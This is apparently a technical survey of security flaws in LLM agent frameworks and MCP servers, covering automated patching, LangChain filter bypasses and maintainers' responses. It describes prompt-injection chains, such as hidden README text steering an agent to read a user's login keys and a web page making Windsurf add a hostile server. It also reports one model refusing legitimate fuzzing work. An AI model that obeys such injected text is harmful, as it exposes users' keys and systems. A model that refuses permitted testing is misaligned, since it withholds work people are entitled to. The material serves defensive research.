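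CodeRover-S receives the input that crashed the program and an automatic crash report, which gives the type of error and the functions that were active when it crashed. This information is often not enough to locate the mistake. For one bug in Kamailio, a telephony server, the developers' fix was in a function that had finished before the crash, so the report didn't list it. CodeRover-S therefore runs the crashing input again and records every function the program calls.

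A language model uses the longer list to search the code and choose where to make changes. The model also gets the names and types of the available variables, since models otherwise tend to invent some, which keeps the patch from compiling. CodeRover-S compiles the patched program and feeds it the crashing input. If the program still crashes, the agent tries again, up to a fixed limit.

With GPT-4o, it produced a patch that passed this check for 309 of 588 real vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs (52.6%), at an average cost of 93 cents per vulnerability. The check requires only that the patch compiles and that one input no longer triggers the flaw, so a patch that disabled the whole feature could pass.

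Checking how closely a patch resembles the developers' own fix is a poor substitute for running the patch. On a standard measure of code similarity, patches that stopped the crash averaged 0.873 and those that didn't averaged 0.878.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later systems added stricter checks. The system in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) also runs the project's existing tests, which should catch a patch that disables a feature. PatchAgent, another repair agent, fixed over 90% of 178 real vulnerabilities, according to *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026).

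Some automatic patches have reached users. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research that hasn't been peer reviewed, reports that Google's CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects by October 2025. OpenAI's Defense Factory, a repair pipeline for partner organisations, had to withdraw only 0.53% of its fixes. This low rate suggests that the fixes rarely broke anything, but it isn't strong evidence that they stopped every version of the attack. The review also finds that checking patches is the least measured part of the field and that most of the evidence comes from the systems' developers.

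*P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) tests how reliably blocking a proof-of-concept exploit shows that a flaw is fixed. One agent writes a working exploit, and another patches the program to block it. The first agent then attacks the patched program with a different exploit for the same flaw. Every exploit that gets through becomes a permanent test that later patches must pass. The team ran this on 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects. In 41 of the runs, the first agent got past a patch that had already blocked the original exploit.

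Human developers make the same mistake. Plexus-utils, a Java library, had a flaw that let an archive write files outside the folder chosen for extraction. The developers' 2016 fix checked that each file's path began with the folder's path. If the folder was called `target`, a file in a neighbouring folder called `target_EVIL` still passed the check, because its path began with the same characters. The developers fixed this more than nine years later.

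The 41% may be somewhat too high, because Iranmanesh and colleagues asked for different exploits but did not automatically check that they differed. The gain in the final patches was also modest. P2Patch's patches blocked an average of 84.7% of attacks that the agents never saw, compared with 78.1% for a single repair attempt. The cost rose from $0.45 to $2.09 per vulnerability, which still seems cheap for a security fix.

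### Automatic repair of agent frameworks

A ChainFuzzer report contains a prompt, a trace of the tool calls and evidence of the effect. For a repair agent, the trace is probably more useful than a crash report, because it shows how the hostile data passed from tool to tool. P2Patch already starts from findings that connect a source to a sink, but its evaluation covers only C, C++ and Java, while every sink on ChainFuzzer's list is a Python call.

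Retesting is harder. If a developer changes the execution tool and reruns the prompt, the attack may fail only because the model chose a different tool. P2Patch handles a similar problem in ordinary software by treating a test as conclusive only if it shows that the exploit worked or that the program blocked it. Any other result, such as a timeout, doesn't count in the patch's favor. For an agent, a run that never reaches the repaired tool should also count as inconclusive. A developer can avoid most such runs by bypassing the model, as in the calculator's regression test, and replaying the tool calls saved from the original trace.

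*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* describes a test of this kind. It covers 41 known flaws in LangChain, LlamaIndex and similar software, each of which an attacker can trigger through a model. The researchers replaced the live model with fixed hostile outputs and tried five repair tools, each with four models. A patch counted only if it blocked several variants of the attack and kept legitimate uses working.

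On average the tools fixed 25.8% of the flaws. The best combination of tool and model, the coding agent OpenHands with OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, fixed 22 of the 41. AutoCodeRover, on which CodeRover-S is based, fixed between 5 and 11 of the 35 flaws it could attempt, depending on the model. Across all combinations, about a third of attempts succeeded on flaws where code written by the model reached a sink such as `eval`, and just over half succeeded on three flaws in how a program parses or dispatches the model's output. No combination fixed more than two of the seven flaws most like ChainFuzzer's, in which the model chooses a tool or fills in its arguments.

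Many of the failed patches filtered text when they should have controlled the dangerous operation. In LlamaIndex, a model could write a database query that used SQLite's `ATTACH` command to create files on the server. One repair agent blocked queries containing that word, which also rejected harmless queries that used "attach" as a name. LlamaIndex's developers instead put their fix at the sink, using a SQLite feature that approves or denies each operation just before the database performs it, regardless of how the model words the query.

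Researchers have applied automatic repair to agent frameworks, but they started from written descriptions of known flaws. None of these studies turned a report from AgentFuzz or ChainFuzzer into a patch that a framework's maintainers accepted. Most of the components for such a system exist. *Vul4Py* (2026), for example, provides Python vulnerabilities with tests for both the exploit and normal behavior.

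A fuzzing report can't establish what the agent should still be able to do after a repair. A repair tool could make the patch-finding agent pass every security test by removing its ability to execute files. A test that applies a legitimate patch would catch this, but someone has to decide whether the agent should run downloaded scripts at all, and then write the test.

The repair agent also needs supervision. According to *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025), repair agents' patches sometimes add new flaws, including command injection and unsafe uses of `eval`. *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (2025) shows that a hostile bug report can lead a repair agent to make unsafe changes. A proof of concept from ChainFuzzer contains hostile text by design, so a repair agent that reads one should work in a sandbox, and a person should review its patch before release.

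## How maintainers handled 221 reported vulnerabilities

It is unclear from the AgentFuzz and ChainFuzzer papers how many of their findings developers fixed. *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, which Shen, Dai and colleagues presented at the software engineering conference ASE in November 2025, gives a much broader picture of what happens after a report. They collected 221 vulnerabilities in 50 agent applications and labelled each by its cause, the developers' reaction, the type of repair and whether the repair worked. All four authors are at Fudan University, and three also worked on AgentFuzz.

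### How the team chose its cases

The team searched GitHub for "llm agent", took the 100 projects with the most stars and added projects from two curated lists. They removed duplicates, projects with fewer than 1,000 stars and projects that weren't agent applications. Of the 123 left, they studied the 50 with the most stars. These include frameworks such as LangChain and LlamaIndex, so "application" is meant loosely.

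The vulnerabilities came from the CVE catalogue, security advisories on the projects' GitHub pages, and GitHub issues that mention "security" or "vulnerability". The issues matter because some developers fix a flaw without publishing it in a database.

This method leaves out commercial agents that aren't developed on GitHub and flaws that nobody made public. It also leaves out less popular projects, which usually have fewer people to fix flaws, so a typical agent project may well do worse than these 50. But the data could also make maintainers look worse than they are, because it omits flaws fixed quietly after a private email, while finders who get no reply have a reason to complain in public.

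The study is also mostly about attacks on the server that runs the agent. Attacks like the hidden instruction to email a price list fit poorly into its 14 types of vulnerability, so the figures below provide little information about flaws in how a model responds to hostile text.

### Mostly ordinary bugs

The largest group, 95 of the 221 flaws, was in the user interface. Shen and colleagues found that these have much the same causes as flaws in other applications, such as missing permission checks and careless handling of file paths. Another 68 were in the agents' tools. In 52 of those, the application passed the model's output to a tool without adequate checks, as the calculator does with `eval`. Shen and colleagues call these LLM2Tool vulnerabilities.

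The flaws were generally serious, with an average CVSS score of 7.89. Code injection was the most common type, with 48 cases, and the most severe, with an average score of 9.24.

Two flaws in LlamaIndex show why an LLM2Tool vulnerability is harder to repair than an ordinary one. In one, a search function inserted the user's search text into a fixed database query, which an attacker could use to take over the machine. The standard repair, used for decades, is to send the query and the text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as part of the command.

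The other LlamaIndex component uses a model to translate a question into a database query and then runs the result. A user could tell the model to ignore the question and delete a table. The standard repair doesn't help because the model writes the whole query, so there is no fixed part to keep separate from the user's text.

### Repair times and results

Developers repaired 133 of the 221 flaws within 60 days and another 26 later. They hadn't repaired the other 62 when the team collected its data. In 10 cases they acknowledged the risk but changed nothing, and in 52 they ignored the report or disputed it. Unfortunately, the study puts silence and disagreement in one category, even though a developer who disputes a report has at least read it. The paper also gives no cut-off date for the data, so some of the 62 reports may have been recent.

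The median repair took 11 days and the mean was 30.3. A quarter of the repairs took two days or less, and the slowest took 209. These times are good compared with the usual 90-day disclosure deadline, but they exclude the 62 flaws that developers did not repair. If those flaws count as slower than any repair, the median for all 221 is the 111th fastest repair time, which is between 11 days and 50 days (the 75th percentile of the repairs) and probably closer to 50.

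The study also counts a published warning as a repair. So a short repair time doesn't always mean that anyone changed the code.

Shen and colleagues judged 116 of the 159 attempted repairs (73%) effective. Of these, 104 closed the flaw completely, and 12 worked only if the user configured the software properly. The other 43 repairs left the flaw exploitable. Developers never repaired another 62 flaws, so 105 of the 221 (47.5%) remained open.

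The 12 flaws that depend on configuration arguably belong in a separate category. In these cases, developers let users decide what an open-ended tool may do. Shen and colleagues doubt most users know enough to decide well, especially if the safe setting makes the agent less convenient. They suggest building tools that recommend settings for a given use and warn about dangerous ones. Not counting these 12, developers had fully closed fewer than half of all the reported flaws.

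Even the count of 104 fixes may be slightly too high, because the team labelled the results by hand and doesn't describe attacking the patched versions. AutoGPT's web filter probably also looked sound until someone bypassed it with DNS rebinding.

### Six ways to respond to a report

The study sorts the repairs into six strategies:

| Strategy | What the developers do | Flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | Filter out unsafe input, using a list of what is forbidden or a list of what is allowed | 93 |
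| Replacement with a secure implementation | Rewrite the risky feature in a safer way | 34 |
| Security notice | Warn users in the code, in the documentation or when the program runs | 25 |
| Feature removal | Delete the risky feature | 13 |
| Migration to an experimental package | Move the risky code to a separate package and disclaim responsibility for its security | 12 |
| Isolated environment | Run the risky function in a sandbox, such as a container | 2 |

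The counts add up to 179, more than the 159 repaired flaws, because developers sometimes combined strategies.

Sanitisation is popular because it takes little work. A developer can usually add a few checks in front of the dangerous function and leave the rest of the program unchanged.

Isolation is rare, even though the AgentFuzz team recommends it whenever a tool needs its dangerous function. Shen and colleagues give several reasons why containers don't always suit agents. A service with millions of users can't start a new container for every session. Containers also don't work for tasks that must change something outside them, such as updating a database or operating the user's phone. Someone also has to decide what the container may do, such as whether it can connect to the internet.

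The first reason matters mainly to large hosted services. A company that runs an agent for 50 employees can probably afford a container for each session. The figure of two is a bit misleading, because the study counts only responses to reports, and many projects offer a containerised version without anyone having reported a flaw.

### Why 43 repairs failed

In 24 of the 43 failures, the developers had used sanitisation, but the rules were incomplete, so attackers could get around them. In another 17, the developers had only published a warning or moved the code to an experimental package. Shen and colleagues don't explain the remaining two.

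The paper doesn't give a failure rate for each strategy, but its totals allow a rough comparison. About a quarter of the 93 repairs that used sanitisation failed. Developers removed, replaced or isolated a feature 49 times, and at most two of the repairs that did this without also using a filter failed. This suggests that changing what the code can do is much more reliable than filtering what reaches it. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because developers presumably rewrote a feature when they had a safe substitute, and those flaws may have been easier to fix.

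LLM2Tool vulnerabilities account for 24 of the 43 failures and most of the 10 cases in which developers replied but changed nothing. So at most 22 of the 52 LLM2Tool vulnerabilities received an effective repair, compared with at least 94 of the other 169 vulnerabilities. The true gap is probably wider, because developers also ignored or disputed 52 reports, some of which must have concerned LLM2Tool vulnerabilities.

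### PALChain and its list of forbidden functions

Shen and colleagues use PALChain, a LangChain component for maths and logic questions, to show how sanitisation fails. PALChain asks a model to write a Python program that answers the question, runs the program and returns the result. At first it ran whatever the model wrote, so a user could ask for a program that deleted files. The flaw was publicly recorded in July 2023 (GitLab, *CVE-2023-36258*, 2023).

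LangChain's developers added a filter. It parsed the generated program into a syntax tree (a structured outline of the code) and searched the tree for import statements and calls to four forbidden functions, including `exec` and `eval`. If it found any, PALChain refused to run the program.

Researchers at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, noticed that the list didn't include another built-in Python function that can import modules. They told LangChain on 1 September 2023. The next day LangChain put a warning on the package's download page, and then extended the list. GitLab's *CVE-2023-44467* (2023) describes this second flaw as a bypass of the first fix.

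According to GitLab's *CVE-2024-27444* (2024), an attacker could also get past the longer list by using special attributes that Python attaches to its objects. Starting from a harmless value, a program can follow these attributes until it reaches a function that runs commands. The developers added the attributes to the list as well.

Palo Alto Networks attributes the problem to Python itself, a highly dynamic language that offers many ways around such restrictions. A LangChain developer eventually conceded this in a comment that Shen and colleagues quote. The developer retitled a proposed patch because the team couldn't claim that it stopped arbitrary code execution, and added that no one can guarantee a filter that excludes parts of the syntax tree.

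### The move to an experimental package

According to Shen and colleagues, LangChain then moved PALChain to a separate package, `langchain_experimental`, as a compromise after the filters had failed. LangChain's own announcements show a different order of events. LangChain released the experimental package, including PALChain, on 22 July 2023, and by 31 July it had moved every component with a CVE there (LangChain, 2023). The second and third PALChain flaws therefore became public after the move.

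That order makes the move look weaker as a repair. LangChain promised "zero changes to functionality" for the code it moved, so anyone who kept using PALChain was no safer than before. The move did help developers who only wanted LangChain's main package, because they no longer installed a component that runs generated code and so couldn't misuse it. Security scanners also no longer had a reason to flag the main package because of that component. But the move did nothing for users of applications built on PALChain, who may not know which package it came from.

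LangChain later added a stronger barrier in a change titled *Force users to opt-in into code that relies on the python repl*. Developers have to turn on an option called `allow_dangerous_code` before PALChain will run anything. According to the accompanying documentation, the filters won't stop a sophisticated attacker and can't replace a sandbox. The option at least makes developers acknowledge the risk, but once it's on, PALChain is as exposed as before.

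### Listing what is allowed

The developer's comment about the syntax tree also points to an alternative, an allowlist like the one in the calculator's arithmetic-only evaluator. For PALChain, the list would also need to include variables, comparisons and perhaps loops with an iteration limit.

Allowed lists and forbidden lists will both have gaps. When an allowed list lacks something useful, legitimate questions fail and users complain until a developer adds it, but nobody notices that a forbidden list lacks something dangerous until a researcher or an attacker finds it.

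Shen and colleagues object that a list of absolutely safe operations would conflict with the open-ended design of agents and could make a product less competitive. This is a serious objection for general coding agents, whose developers face the same problem with their lists of shell commands. It's much less convincing for PALChain's maths questions, few of which need access to files or the operating system.

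Developers can also make allowed lists more practical by splitting up broad tools. Shen and colleagues suggest that a data analysis agent could have separate tools for fetching data, processing it and drawing charts, instead of one tool that runs any code. The charting tool would not need network access, so its list could leave that out.

LangChain used an allowed list to fix a flaw in its `SitemapLoader`, which downloads every page listed in a website's sitemap. An attacker could add an address from a company's internal network to the sitemap, and the loader would copy that page into the agent's document store, where users could query it. Palo Alto Networks reported this in October 2023, and LangChain added a list that lets users control which domains are permitted. AutoGPT's web filter instead listed forbidden addresses. An allowed list stops an attacker from simply putting an internal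 address in the sitemap, but it may also be bypassed if an attacker who owns a permitted domain can point it at an internal machine.

### Three developers' reasons for not making a repair

Shen and colleagues looked at what developers wrote when they acknowledged a problem without fixing it, and quote comments from three projects. These comments shouldn't be generalized to all 62 unrepaired flaws, since the study gives no reason for most of them.

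The comment from Langflow, a visual tool for building agents, concerns a component that runs Python code. The developer argued that improving its security wasn't worth the effort, because even a sandbox has too many ways out, and that administrators must not let outsiders run code. The argument about sandboxes is weak. Attackers do escape from them, but that takes an additional flaw and more skill. The advice to administrators is more reasonable, since some software is only meant for people who already have full control of the machine. But such software should block everyone else by default and require the administrator to open access deliberately, so that its security doesn't depend on every administrator knowing the rule.

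LlamaIndex has a component that translates questions into database queries. The project's developers responded that such a feature will always have exploits and that developers who build on LlamaIndex have to understand the risks. They also pointed to the project's security policy, under which database query flaws generally don't qualify for a bounty or a CVE.

This position is reasonable, because a library's developers can't know which tables in a customer's database are sensitive. The application developer can give the agent a database account that can only read certain tables, so that no query the model writes can delete anything. LlamaIndex could still have made that setup the default, or refused to run queries that change data unless the developer asked for it. Its developers can also add controls at the database itself, as they did when they blocked SQLite's `ATTACH` command. The policy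 on CVEs also means that a developer who relies on a scanner to find known risks won't learn about this one. The dispute over a default in MCP is also about whether the supplier or the developer has to make a dangerous feature safe.

MetaGPT is an agent that writes software and has to run its code to test it. One of its developers called the vulnerability report reasonable in a sense but replied that there is always a trade-off between security and functionality. Shen and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a program that cleans up old files. MetaGPT has to let the program delete files to test it, so a filter that blocks deletion would break a legitimate task.

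This argument is convincing against a filter, but it is a weak reason to reject a sandbox. The cleanup program can delete files in a temporary copy of the project, and the test will be as informative as one on the real disk. The practical limits of containers hardly apply here, because the test doesn't have to make lasting changes to the host machine. A few programs need a live service or special hardware to test, and the user may have to approve those runs. For the rest, a sandbox would have given MetaGPT most of the security without losing the functionality.

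Shen and colleagues conclude that there is no accepted boundary between a feature and a vulnerability in open-ended tools, and they want governments and industry bodies to write standards for common uses of agents. A standard could settle who is responsible for the database account or the sandbox. It would be less useful for deciding what a particular tool should be able to do, because that depends so much on what its users want.

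### LangChain's core package: a new default and its gaps

In 2023, LangChain wanted a core package with no security vulnerabilities. Moving PALChain out of the package couldn't achieve that alone. In December 2025, a critical flaw became public in `langchain-core`, the code that the rest of the framework builds on. Cyata, the security company whose researcher reported the flaw, stressed that it wasn't in a particular tool or add-on.

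The flaw was in serialisation, which converts a program's objects into text for storage and back again. LangChain marks its own stored objects with a special key. It failed to neutralise this key when storing ordinary data that contained it. When LangChain read the data back, it therefore treated an attacker's text as a genuine LangChain object. OSV's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025), an entry in an open vulnerability database, lists the flaw as CVE-2025-68664 with a severity of 9.3.

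An attacker without direct access to the stored data could use a prompt injection to get the model to put the special key in the extra fields that accompany its reply. The application might then store the reply and read it back without anyone checking those fields. Under the old default settings, this could reveal passwords and API keys in the server's environment variables.

LangChain fixed the faulty conversion and changed three defaults, according to OSV's 2026 copy of the advisory. By default, the functions that read objects back now accept only classes on an allowed list. They no longer fetch secrets from the environment unless a developer asks for them, and they block Jinja2 templates, which can run code. The old code already restricted objects to LangChain's own packages, but those contain many more classes than most applications need, including some that open network connections or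 files as soon as a program creates an object from them.

This made the repair more disruptive than PALChain's filters. Developers who store their own classes now have to name them, and those who use Jinja2 templates have to turn off the check. Most users only store standard messages and documents, so they didn't have to change anything. The disruption seems justified, because the repair fixes the present mistake in the conversion code and also limits the damage from the next one.

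In May 2026, OSV's *LangChain vulnerable to unsafe deserialization of attacker-controlled objects* (2026) listed a follow-up flaw, CVE-2026-44843. Some of LangChain's older functions overrode the new, narrower default with the widest allowed list when they read data back. An attacker who could send structured data to certain applications could have it rebuilt as a message from the system or the assistant. If the application kept that message in the chat history, the model would treat it as real in later turns. An attacker could also bypass one of the checks on the special key.

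The flaw affected only applications that passed structured input from strangers into LangChain without validating it. Applications that first reduced the input to plain text were probably safe. LangChain released fixes in versions 1.3.3 and 0.3.85 and is retiring the older functions. Future versions will require callers to specify which objects to load. This is stricter than a default list and removes a convenience that led to the older code allowing every object. An allowed list protects only the code that uses it, so a developer who adds one has to find every place that bypasses or widens it.

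### LangChain's file paths

LangChain handled another core flaw differently. The function `load_prompt` reads a stored prompt from a configuration, which may refer to other files. According to OSV's *LangChain Core has Path Traversal vulnerabilites in legacy `load_prompt` functions* (2026), LangChain didn't check where those files were. An attacker who could influence the configuration could therefore read files elsewhere on the server, but only those with certain extensions, such as `.txt` and `.json`. Cloud passwords are often in such files. The flaw, CVE-2026-34070, became public in March 2026 with a severity of 7.5. In its 2023 reorganisation, LangChain had already dealt with a different vulnerability in `load_prompt`, which concerned prompts stored as Python files.

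The fix, in version 1.2.22, rejects any path that starts from the root of the disk or contains "..", which moves up to a parent folder. Developers who trust their configurations can turn the check off. The check uses a list of forbidden patterns, although LangChain had adopted an allowed list for stored objects three months earlier. A quick filter is easier to justify here because the affected functions are old and undocumented, and LangChain plans to remove them in version 2.0.0. LangChain advises users to switch to the functions that use the allowed list.

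Developers on the older 0.3 series needed a separate fix. CodSpeed's *backport path-traversal fix to v0.3*, a performance test of a proposed change, shows that someone copied the fix to that series and LangChain accepted it. The OSV entry lists only 1.2.22 as the fixed version, so developers who relied on it might have thought they needed a major upgrade.

Checking a path for forbidden patterns can miss unsafe symbolic links, which are files that point to other locations. A link inside the permitted folder has a harmless-looking path even if it leads to a password file somewhere else. In June 2026, OSV's *Path traversal and sandbox escape in LangChain file-search middleware and loaders* (2026) listed related flaws in which LangChain failed to keep file searches and configuration loaders inside their intended folder. Some of the code checked the starting folder but not where a link led, and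 some compared paths only by their opening characters, a mistake the plexus-utils developers had also made in Java.

LangChain fixed these flaws with the equivalent of an allowlist. The repaired code follows any links to find the file's real location and reads the file only if that location is inside the permitted folder, so developers don't have to anticipate every way to write a path that leads outside it. LangChain had no evidence that attackers had used the flaws. It still recommends running file tools in a container with a dedicated folder.

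## Model Context Protocol: a repaired Git server and a disputed default

Many agents now get their tools from separate programs called MCP servers, which anyone can write. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 and, according to the protocol's blog, donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation in 2025. Anthropic took almost six months to repair three flaws in its example server for Git, the system programmers use to record changes to their files. It declined to change how MCP programs start a local server because it doesn't consider the current method a flaw.

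### How an agent starts and calls a server

The application that contains the agent is called the host, and the part that communicates with a server is the client. To use a local server, the host needs a command that starts it. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* gives the usual configuration for the Git server:

```
"command": "uvx",
"args": ["mcp-server-git", "--repository", "path/to/git/repo"]
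```

`uvx` downloads and runs Python packages. The client runs the command as a subprocess, a second program under its control, and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output, the text channels that an operating system gives every program. This method is called STDIO. Model Context Protocol's *Transports* (2025) recommends that clients support it whenever possible. Servers on other machines communicate over HTTP instead.

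The client then asks the server for a list of its tools, each with a description and an argument format. The model chooses a tool and writes the arguments, the client forwards them, and the server runs its code and returns the result. The protocol defines the format of these messages but doesn't limit what the server's code may do.

An attacker can therefore do damage through a tool's arguments or through the command that starts the server. The Git server's flaws involved its tools' arguments.

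### Three flaws in the Git server

The `--repository` setting is supposed to confine the Git server to one repository, a project folder whose history Git records. A Cyata researcher reading the code noticed that the server never checked the path in a tool call against this setting, so the agent could work on any repository the server's account could reach (CVE-2025-68145). The `git_init` tool, which creates repositories, also accepted any folder (CVE-2025-68143).

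An attacker could combine the two flaws through a prompt injection, for instance in a project's README file. The hidden text would tell the agent to turn the folder with the user's login keys into a repository and then read the keys with Git commands. The keys would then be in the model's context, but the attacker would need another tool to send them out.

Cyata reported these two flaws on 24 June 2025 through HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports. The next day the report was marked "informative", a label for reports that don't call for a fix. Cyata kept looking for a more direct effect and found one in `git_diff`, which compares versions of files. The tool passed its `target` argument straight to Git. If the argument began with `--output=`, Git treated it as an option and overwrote whatever file the attacker had named with the comparison, which was usually empty (CVE-2025-68144).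 `git_checkout` had the same weakness.

Cyata sent a second report on 6 July describing this flaw and a way to run code. Anthropic reopened the case on 24 July and accepted it on 10 September. The first report had already identified two real mistakes in the code, so the delay came from judging them by the damage Cyata had demonstrated by then.

### Why a file-system server made them worse

To run code, Cyata combined the Git server with Anthropic's file-system server, which reads and writes files. A repository's Git settings can name a "clean filter", a command that Git runs on a file when the user stages it for the next commit. The Git server had no tool for writing such a setting, and the file-system server had no tool for running a command.

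With both servers available, a manipulated agent could use `git_init` to create a repository in a folder where it was allowed to write. It could then use the file-system server to write a filter and a hostile script there, and call `git_add` to stage a file matching the filter, which would make Git run the script. Cyata had first considered a Git hook, a script that Git runs at set moments, but a hook, unlike a filter, needs a permission that the file-system server can't set.

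This is the kind of chain ChainFuzzer looks for, except that the tools come from separate programs. The developer of one server can't know which others a user will install. The severity scores are also little help in judging the chain, because they rate each flaw separately. The Hacker News (2026) lists the `git_diff` flaw at 8.1 under CVSS version 3 and 6.4 under version 4, and the path flaw at 7.1 and 6.3.

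### What the three repairs changed

Anthropic removed `git_init` entirely. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025), a record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, the server was meant to work only on existing repositories. Users lost little, because they can still create a new repository by hand with a single command. Removing the tool also means there is no filter for an attacker to bypass.

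To fix the path flaw, the server now follows any symbolic links to find the real locations of the configured and requested repositories. It then checks that the requested path is inside the configured repository, as INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) explains. LangChain later used the same method for its file searches.

According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), the repaired server rejects any `git_diff` or `git_checkout` argument that starts with a dash, and uses Git to confirm that the argument names a real version in the repository. The second check is stronger because it accepts only values the tool can use.

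The server's version numbers are dates, and `git_init` was gone by version 2025.9.25, about two weeks after Anthropic accepted the report. The other two repairs and all three CVE identifiers came on 17 December. By then, nearly twice the usual 90 days had passed since the first report. INCIBE's records list 2025.12.17 as the repaired version, while Cyata and The Hacker News list 2025.12.18, so it is safer to check for the later version.

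These repairs may not stop every attack that uses both servers. If the file-system server can write inside a repository that the agent is allowed to use, a manipulated agent could presumably add a filter to that repository's settings and then call `git_add`. None of the three repairs addresses this. Cyata says some of the ways an agent can write files are now more restricted, but still advises users to check which servers they run together. Blocking the file tool from every `.git` folder would be a sensible further step.

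Users also have to make sure they are running the new version. Trovato warns in *How to Actually Patch CVE-2025-68145* that `uvx` can keep using a cached copy. `uvx` may also start an old copy of the server that was installed separately, and old container images can run an old version too. The configuration file looks the same in all these cases.

A notice in the Model Context Protocol server repository describes its servers as educational examples that aren't ready for production, and excludes them from bug bounties. The warning is reasonable, but developers learn from examples and copy them. Techzine reports that Cyata's chief executive called the repository's Git server the "canonical" one.

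### VIPER-MCP: searching 39,884 repositories

Cyata found its flaws by reading the code of one server. In *VIPER-MCP*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) automated the search and ran it on 39,884 open-source server repositories from GitHub. Their system looks for three types of flaw, in which an argument passed to a server's tool reaches an operating-system command, a web request or a file path without an adequate check.

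It starts with CodeQL, a program that searches code for patterns. CodeQL reports every route from a tool's argument to a sink with no recognised check along the way. Each report gives a file and a line but not the tool, so a second pass finds the function around that line and matches it to a tool the agent can call.

A language model then writes four prompts in different styles, such as a request to diagnose a fault or a step in a larger workflow. A test agent runs them against the server while an oracle monitors the sinks. Another model gives each attempt two scores from 0 to 10, one for choosing the right tool and one for how far the hostile data got. VIPER-MCP then picks and rewrites prompts much as AgentFuzz does.

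AgentFuzz relied on the model to copy a user's data into the tool call unchanged, but Sun and colleagues found that models often clean it up. One server, context-sync, puts a file path between double quotes in a shell command, so an attacker can close the quotes and add a command. The model kept escaping the quotes or replacing the odd-looking path with a normal one. VIPER-MCP needed eight rounds to succeed, which it did after presenting the path as a string that must not be altered. A test with one or two prompts would probably have missed the vulnerability.

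In all, the team confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws, each with an attack that had a visible effect. That is about one for every 376 repositories, but the rest may still have flaws. VIPER-MCP doesn't test for SQL injection, for example, and it can't test a server that needs an outside service to start.

The team also tested VIPER-MCP on 130 servers with known flaws and 130 that two experts had judged clean. It found flaws in 120 of the vulnerable servers and reported none in the clean ones. However, VIPER-MCP had itself discovered 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers. Sun and colleagues attribute the ten misses to types of flaw that it doesn't cover, so all ten were presumably among the other 63. The miss rate on those 63 would then be 16%, compared with the 7.7% that the paper reports for all 130.

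A scanner from Cisco did much worse, finding 35 of the 130 vulnerable servers and wrongly flagging 32 clean ones. It mainly checks a server's tool descriptions and configuration, which don't show how the code handles an argument.

VIPER-MCP triggered flaws in up to 88 servers when GPT-5.4-mini wrote and scored the prompts, but in at most two with Claude Haiku 4.5, because that model refused to help. Safety training can therefore hinder people testing their own software.

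Sun and colleagues reported all 106 flaws to the developers and had received 67 CVE identifiers when they wrote the paper. They don't say how many of the flaws were fixed. Like the AgentFuzz team, they masked the CVE numbers, but they named the applications and printed working attack prompts for several of them. One prompt gives an attacker full control inside the container of bytebot, a desktop agent with 11,000 GitHub stars. Masking the numbers therefore hides little from attackers and makes it harder for bytebot users to find out whether a fix exists.

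To fix command injection, the team prefers to pass a program its arguments as a list rather than build the command as text. This stops an attacker from adding a second command, but it isn't always enough. In the `git_diff` flaw, the Git server already passed `target` as a separate argument and Git still read it as an option, so the developer also has to check the value.

### The command that starts a server

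Sun and colleagues excluded deployment settings from their search, along with tools meant to run commands. The STDIO dispute is about a function that falls into both categories.

Researchers at OX Security, a software security company, tested GPT Researcher, an agent that writes research reports. The agent let users add an MCP server by entering the command that starts the server. The researchers entered an unrelated operating-system command instead. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, GPT Researcher ran the command, then returned an error because no server had started.

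They traced the behaviour to the official MCP software development kits (SDKs), the libraries developers use to build clients and servers. In Python, a developer puts a command and its arguments into an object called `StdioServerParameters`, and the SDK runs them. This is harmless if the developer has written the command directly, as in `python myapp.py`. But if the application takes the command from a web form, anyone who can use the form can run any program on the machine. In taint-style terms, the form is the source and the launch function is the sink.

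In April 2026, OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* called this a critical vulnerability at the core of the protocol. The company said it had run commands on six live platforms and made more than 30 disclosures.

Some applications had a form like GPT Researcher's. Others tried to restrict the command and failed. Flowise, a visual tool for building agents, allowed only certain programs and removed special characters. But it allowed `npx`, whose `-c` option runs any command placed after it. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes using this option to bypass Flowise's checks in a single step.

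The agent platform Letta offered only HTTP connections on its web page, but its server still accepted STDIO. The researchers intercepted their own request, changed the connection type and added a command, which ran on Letta's production servers.

The attack on Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent, used indirect prompt injection. A hostile web page contained instructions to add an MCP server. The agent added it to the file that lists the user's servers, and Windsurf started it without asking the user.

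### Ten CVEs and three patches

OX lists ten CVEs and gives each project's response at the time of publication:

| Project | CVE | How the attacker supplies the command | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-30623 | Server configuration, after login | Patched |
| Bisheng | CVE-2026-33224 | Web interface, after open registration | Patched |
| DocsGPT | CVE-2026-26015 | Altered network request | Patched |
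| Upsonic | CVE-2026-30625 | Options of an allowed program | Warning added |
| GPT Researcher | CVE-2025-65720 | Web interface | Reported only |
| Agent Zero | CVE-2026-30624 | Web interface | Reported only |
| Fay | CVE-2026-30618 | Web interface | Reported only |
| Langchain-Chatchat | CVE-2026-30617 | Web interface | Reported only |
| Jaaz | CVE-2026-30616 | Network request | Reported only |
| Windsurf | CVE-2026-30615 | Web page read by the agent | Reported only |

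OX Security's summary lists Bisheng's number for Jaaz as well, so the number given here for Jaaz comes from the company's longer list, *MCP Supply Chain Advisory*.

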